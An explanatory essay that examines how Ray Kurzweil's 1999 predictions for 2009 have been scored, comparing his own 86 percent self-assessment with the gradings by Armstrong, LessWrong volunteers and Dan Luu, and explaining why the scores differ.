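He illustrates this with a $20,000 bet that he and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor made in 2002 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. A computer passes if human judges who question it in writing cannot tell it from a person. In a film Kurzweil made, a computer character called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil concedes that Kapor would win the money, but asks whose vision of the future would have been correct.

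This argument is a good one when applied to the Turing test, because Kapor and Kurzweil disagreed about whether machines would reach human intelligence in the foreseeable future. The date now looks like less of a weak point than it did in 2010. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. The test in the bet is harder, with interviews lasting hours.

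The argument works less well for 2009. Few people in 1999 thought that light tablets or stacked chips were centuries away, so Kurzweil mainly added the date. A few years also matter a great deal in his own theory, because if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a forecast that comes true three years late was too high by a factor of eight. Rennie also points out that timing was Kurzweil's reason for forecasting. A company that had built a product on the expectation of automated highways or instant speech translation by 2009 would have been in trouble.

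There is also the question of whether the twelve "essentially correct" predictions did come true soon afterward. Kurzweil expected them to within "the next year or couple of years". Supercomputers came close to that, reaching his target in 2012 or 2013. At least four others did not:

- A computer for every student came roughly ten years late.
- High-resolution screens on rings and pins are still rare in 2026.
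- Flying weapons "the size of small birds, or smaller" are not in wide use either. Kurzweil's example of a drone in service, the Raven, had a wingspan of four and a half feet and carried cameras rather than weapons.
- Translating telephones arrived in stages. Skype began testing live translation of calls in late 2014, Samsung built it into a phone in January 2024, and Apple added it to the iPhone in September 2025.

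Apps that translate face-to-face conversations became popular well before 2024, so the delay for translation is about five to fifteen years, depending on whether the device has to translate an actual phone call. Eyeglass displays have taken even longer to become popular, though Kurzweil's prediction needs no extra time because he claimed only that they were in use. Google's attempt to sell them to the public ended in 2015 after less than two years. In September 2025, Meta began selling glasses with a display in one lens for $799, but most of the smart glasses people have bought so far have no display.

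### Rennie, Knapp and Kurzweil's replies

Rennie, a former editor in chief of Scientific American, wrote his article before Kurzweil had released the full analysis. He had only the totals from the letter and the defenses of Anissimov's seven cases, so he had to guess the other marks. He wondered how automated highways could fit into a score of 94 percent, and suspected that Kurzweil regarded them as at least partly or imminently correct. Kurzweil marks them wrong in the essay. Rennie's doubts about economic growth were better founded.

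Rennie's main criticism, which doesn't depend on the individual marks, is that Kurzweil's clearest successes are often unoriginal and that the others have so many loopholes that hardly anything could prove them false. His example of an unoriginal success is from an earlier book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), which admirers praise for foreseeing the public Internet. France had been giving telephone subscribers free terminals for its Minitel network since 1981. By 1987 the French were using almost three million of them for activities such as looking up phone numbers and chatting with strangers, and about 750,000 Americans subscribed to online services. These precedents make the prediction less impressive, though Rennie accepts that they don't make it wrong.

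To illustrate the loopholes, he cites a 2005 talk in which Kurzweil said that computers would "disappear" by 2010. Taken literally, this was false. If it meant that phones and other small devices would do the work of computers, it had already happened, since BlackBerry and Treo smartphones had been on sale since 2002. The predictions about keyboards and eyeglass displays in the 2009 chapter have the same problem, because the reading that makes them true of 2009 also makes them true of the 1990s.

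Rennie also thinks Kurzweil is inconsistent about how his predictions should be read. Kurzweil had told Anissimov that reviews should avoid "myopic interpretations" of his words, yet he often defends a prediction by its exact wording. In the essay, he reads "embedded in clothing" loosely enough to include pockets, but insists that "commonly used" does not mean ubiquitous. Either approach could be reasonable if he applied it throughout, but choosing between them case by case will tend to raise the score.

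Kurzweil published an objection to the article. It opened with the word "foolproof" and emphasized it, according to an editor's note that IEEE Spectrum added on December 30, 2010. The magazine admitted that Rennie had never used the word and that an editor had inserted it after he checked the text. Kurzweil was right to complain, but the mistake has no bearing on Minitel or three-dimensional chips.

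A similar exchange followed in March 2012, when Alex Knapp, also working from a short selection, wrote in Forbes that the predictions for 2009 were mostly inaccurate. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, objecting to the selection and to Knapp's reading of it, and pointing to his own review of all 147 predictions. By then the dispute followed a pattern in which critics cited predictions that looked plainly false and Kurzweil replied that they had left out more than a hundred others.

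### How the figure spread

The 86 percent figure reached a much larger audience than the essay behind it. Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, helped spread it. In a widely shared article of January 2015, he wrote that 115 of the 147 predictions Kurzweil had made since the 1990s were correct and another 12 essentially correct, for an accuracy rate of 86 percent. His numbers match the essay's, but he misdescribed the predictions. All 147 come from one book and concern one year, and Kurzweil has made many others since the 1990s.

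Newspapers then cited the figure to support Kurzweil's new forecasts. In March 2023, several reported that he expected humans to achieve immortality by 2030 and that he had been right 86 percent of the time. Similar stories were still appearing in 2025, usually without mentioning that Kurzweil had scored his own predictions.

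## What did outside graders find, and why do the scores differ?

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, counted 63 paragraphs of predictions in the 2009 chapter and drew ten at random to grade. Because the sample was random, Kurzweil's complaint that critics pick out his misses doesn't apply to it. Armstrong aimed to grade each prediction strictly on its wording, with no credit for near misses. But he allowed a grace period to the end of 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had squeezed many predictions into a ten-year format.

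Armstrong found five of the ten paragraphs true to some extent and four false to some extent. He couldn't decide about the tenth, on the economy, partly because the size of the "underclass" rises or falls depending on how one measures it. Some of his marks look lenient. He rated the prediction that cables were disappearing "weakly true" although his own office was full of them, and he gave the prediction about talking computers the same mark because of Siri.

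### What ten paragraphs can show

Ten is a small sample, so Armstrong used Bayes' rule to work out how much it says about the whole chapter. Let p be the share of all 63 paragraphs that are true. He started from a uniform prior, which treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Five true paragraphs and four false ones then make each value of p more or less likely in proportion to:

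p^5 × (1 − p)^4

He gave the undecided paragraph an even chance of being true or false. That multiplies the formula by ½p + ½(1 − p), which equals ½ for any p, so the paragraph doesn't affect the result. The result is a Beta(6,5) distribution with a mean of 6/11, or about 55 percent, and 95 percent of the probability lies between roughly 26 and 81 percent.

Kurzweil's 86 percent is at about the 99th percentile of this distribution, so if Armstrong's marks are right, there is less than a 1 percent chance that the true share is that high. When Armstrong counted the undecided paragraph and one of the false ones as true, 86 percent was still at about the 95th percentile.

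The calculation depends on the ten marks being right, but other people marked the same paragraphs very differently. A LessWrong commenter called satt put the score at 10 to 20 percent. Armstrong had given "weakly true" when most of a paragraph was correct, whereas satt wanted every part to be basically right. Another reader gave Kurzweil 4 out of 10 and thought that was generous. Armstrong was surprised, because he thought he had erred on the strict side.

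### The volunteer grading

Armstrong then recruited volunteers on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine followed through. He published the results in January 2013 in *Assessing Kurzweil*.

This time Armstrong divided the chapter into 172 statements. Each volunteer received them in a different random order and worked down the list, marking each on a five-point scale from true to false. The grace period again ran to 2011. Armstrong told the volunteers to decide what a vague word such as "routinely" would have meant to a reader in 1999, and not to give Kurzweil the benefit of the doubt. He also told them to ignore neighboring statements and to apply "no penalty for triviality", as *Assessing Kurzweil* puts it.

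The volunteers made 531 assessments, or about three per statement. One of them, Olivia Schaefer, graded all 172 statements, and the least active graded ten. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, give the exact counts:

| Mark | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Cannot decide | 58 | 11% |
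| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

Armstrong reports that 42 percent of the marks were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. The first figure comes from adding rounded numbers, and the actual share, 228 of 531 marks, is closer to 43 percent. Schaefer supplied nearly a third of the marks, but weighting the nine volunteers equally changes the results by only about one percentage point.

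A second group graded the statements on Youtopia, a site where people earned points for good deeds. They graded more harshly, rating 30 percent true or weakly true and 57 percent false or weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues consider this grading less rigorous because the volunteers could choose which statements to grade. That choice can't explain much of the difference, since together they graded all but one statement. A likelier reason is that only about five people took part, so one severe grader could have had a large effect. Their instructions also left out the rule about ignoring neighboring statements, so a false claim may have lowered the grade of an easy one next to it.

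In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, and 34 graders found them much less accurate than those for 2009. About a quarter of the marks were true or weakly true, and half were plainly false.

### Luu's 7 percent

The lowest score comes from the programmer Dan Luu, who published it in 2022 as part of a long comparison of futurists. Luu graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions rather than the 2009 chapter. He used the version Peter Diamandis linked to in 2015, in the article that helped spread the 86 percent figure. The list draws on several books and runs from 1985 to 2019. Luu counted 4 of 59 predictions as correct, or 7 percent. Including three more that someone could argue were correct gives 7 of 62, or 11 percent.

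Only about 15 items on the list are for 2009, and Luu declined to grade three of those. He thought two were too poorly defined, including the one about a trillion calculations per second, and he didn't look up the third. One prediction he passed was that people could give their computers spoken commands, though he thought even this was wrong in spirit. So the 7 percent figure is not a score for the chapter, and the list has too few items from the chapter to give one.

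The list also paraphrases Kurzweil, sometimes in ways that make a prediction harder to fulfill. One item is that most books will be read on screens rather than paper, but Kurzweil wrote only that people "routinely" read books on small displays.

Luu also criticized the LessWrong gradings and Holden Karnofsky's use of them. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was asking whether long-range forecasts deserve any trust. In June 2022 he called Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits. Luu objected that this verdict is too generous because it counts weakly true marks in Kurzweil's favor and relies on totals across all the statements. Luu considers those totals meaningless because graders chose which statements to skip.

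For the 2009 predictions, the complaint about skipping doesn't match Armstrong's account of the method. Each volunteer graded predictions in a random order, with only three departures from it in 531 assessments, so someone who stopped early had still graded a random sample. Luu also counts eight graders and 506 marks, and says that Armstrong was the one who graded everything. The complaint fits the later grading somewhat better, since 4 of its 34 graders left gaps, but excluding them made no visible difference to the result.

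Luu's alternative is to average the marks for each prediction and round to the nearest point on the scale. For 2019, only 3 of 105 predictions come out as true by this method, although 12 percent of the individual marks were "true". But averaging pulls disputed predictions toward the middle. If two thirds of the graders mark a prediction true and one third mark it false, the average rounds to "weakly true". The share rated false also falls, from half of the marks to 32 of the 105 predictions. So the 3 predictions rated true are those that nearly every grader accepted.

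Luu makes a stronger case that three marks per statement are too few to settle any single prediction, and that nobody checked the volunteers' facts.

### How the graders divided the chapter

| Grader | Material | Share counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 predictions | 86% |
| Armstrong, 2012 | 10 of 63 paragraphs | 50% |
| satt, 2012 | The same 10 paragraphs | 10–20% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 statements | 43% |
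| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | 171 of the 172 statements | 30% |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 predictions for 1985 to 2019 | 7% |

All of these graders except Luu scored the same dozen pages, but they disagreed on how many predictions the pages contain. Kurzweil first counted 108 and then 147. Two sentences about roads are the clearest example. Kurzweil predicts that intelligent roads will be in use, mainly for long trips, and then adds in the next sentence that most local roads will still be ordinary.

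Armstrong listed these as two statements for the volunteers. One of the nine marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil one out of two. In the pilot, Armstrong graded the paragraph as a whole and marked it false.

Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* disagreed about whether it is fairer to grade each statement separately or the passage as a whole. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be mainly for long-distance travel and that local roads would be ordinary. Some readers counted these as two claims and thought he should get credit for the second, which came true. Others answered that anyone who hears the first claim already assumes the second, so the second adds almost nothing. Splitting a passage can also lower Kurzweil's score, because several statements that depend on one false claim are all marked wrong, whereas someone grading the whole passage would count one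 miss.

Grading by paragraph can give a much lower score than grading by statement. Dividing 63 paragraphs into 172 statements gives about 2.7 statements per paragraph. If each statement has a 43 percent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that a whole paragraph is true is roughly 0.43^2.7, or about 10 percent. The real figure would be higher, because claims in the same paragraph tend to be true or false together. Still, the estimate is close to satt's score, and satt also expected that grading sentence by sentence would have raised that score.

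The same problem arises when one sentence contains several predictions. Luu's list has people using personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu accepted the book-sized computers but marked the whole prediction false because the sizes are joined by "and" rather than "or". A grader who split it into four predictions would have given Kurzweil one out of four.

How the predictions were divided explains much less of the gap between Kurzweil and the volunteers, because their totals of 147 and 172 predictions are not very different. Even if the volunteers' list contained all of Kurzweil's predictions plus 25 false ones, his 127 successes would still be 74 percent of the total.

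### Partial credit and extra time

The volunteers' score falls from 43 to 27 percent if only marks of plain "true" count, and rises to 48 percent if the undecided marks are left out. Kurzweil's score also depends on partial credit. It is 78 percent if only his "entirely correct" predictions count and 98 percent if the "partially correct" ones count too. The gap is therefore about 50 percentage points on a strict count and slightly more on a lenient one. Even if every mark except "false" counted as a success, the volunteers' score would be only 68 percent.

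The grace period doesn't explain the gap either, since both sides allowed one and Kurzweil's adds only 8 percentage points to his score. In Armstrong's pilot, one of the ten paragraphs, about computer-controlled walking machines for people with paraplegia, passed only because of the extra time.

### Words, facts and sympathies

Most of the difference between Kurzweil and the volunteers must therefore come from how they judged the same claims. The chapter's frequency words can be read in different ways. Armstrong took "ubiquitous" to mean that something can be found everywhere, so he counted the prediction about talking computers as weakly true because of Siri. If it means that nearly everyone has one, the prediction was false, since most people in 2011 did not own an iPhone that could run Siri. One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* thought that Kurzweil calls a thing "common" once it is on sale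 and "typical" once it no longer surprises anyone, which are looser standards than most people would use.

The graders also knew different things. Kurzweil follows new devices closely and could name products that the volunteers had probably never heard of, though this may also lead him to overestimate how widespread they are. When satt graded the pilot paragraphs, he would have marked the one about walking machines false if Armstrong had not linked to a newspaper article. In a sample of ten, that changed the score by ten percentage points.

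The effect of graders' sympathy for Kurzweil is harder to measure. Armstrong read Kurzweil's self-assessment after finishing his own and found that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favor, though he allowed that Kurzweil might have meant something different from what he wrote. The volunteers also knew whose predictions they were grading. Armstrong thought it would be impractical to find people who were well informed about technology but didn't know Kurzweil's predictions, although several readers disagreed and suggested hiring strangers online. People on forums about the future may like Kurzweil's ideas more than most people do, or they may be keener to prove him wrong. The two groups of volunteers differed by 13 points, which suggests how much a change of graders can matter, although their slightly different instructions may account for some of the difference.

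### Easy predictions and the missing baseline

These percentages don't measure how hard the predictions were. The volunteers had to grade trivial statements the same way as bold ones, and one later complained that several of the true predictions seemed obvious, including that China had become a powerful economic player and that nanoengineering was not yet practical.

Other readers suspected that hindsight made some predictions look easier than they were. China's economy was already the world's seventh largest in 1999 and was growing faster than the six ahead of it, but it could have stalled, as Japan's had. One commenter, who shared an office with the best-known advocate of nanotechnology, Eric Drexler, had the impression that people in 1999 expected the field to be huge. A critic replied that enthusiasts held this view, rather than professional chemists.

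Many of the predictions are also correlated. A forecaster who expects Moore's law to continue can turn that belief into separate predictions about laptops, supercomputers and software, which will mostly succeed or fail together. The 172 statements therefore provide less evidence than 172 independent ones would. Armstrong's Bayesian estimate, which assumes the ten paragraphs are independent, somewhat understates the uncertainty.

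Judging a score requires knowing what an informed person in 1999, or a simple rule, would have scored on the same questions. Armstrong argued that even 30 percent is much better than chance, because a specific claim can be false in many more ways than it can be true. This holds for randomly generated claims, but nobody who knew anything about technology would have guessed at random. Armstrong and colleagues call 42 percent impressive because many of the predictions were quite specific, but they admit that the predictions' difficulty is very hard to judge afterward.

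A skeptic who had denied all 172 statements in 1999 would have scored 46 percent on the volunteers' marks, slightly more than Kurzweil. That doesn't make the skeptic a better forecaster, since someone who denies that computers will be in earrings tells us very little about what will happen instead. The percentage alone therefore can't show whether a forecaster had foresight or was only being cautious.

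Readers suggested better tests. One proposed giving some graders reversed versions of the predictions, to see whether people tend to agree with whatever they read. Another proposed grading, for comparison, a 1998 book by Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future by psychic means and predicted a cure for most cancers within ten years. A third had read Kurzweil's book in high school when it came out and remembered noting in the margins which predictions seemed right, and those notes would have been a real but very small baseline.

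Luu graded other forecasters by similar rules. Kurzweil's 7 percent is close to the scores of the physicist Michio Kaku, at 3 percent, and the futurist Patrick Dixon, at 10 percent. Steve Yegge, a programmer who had worked at Amazon, got about half of nine predictions right, but they were mostly for the next five to ten years and concerned his own industry. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, usually by betting against people who expected something extreme. These forecasters all answered different questions, so their scores can't be used to rank their skill.
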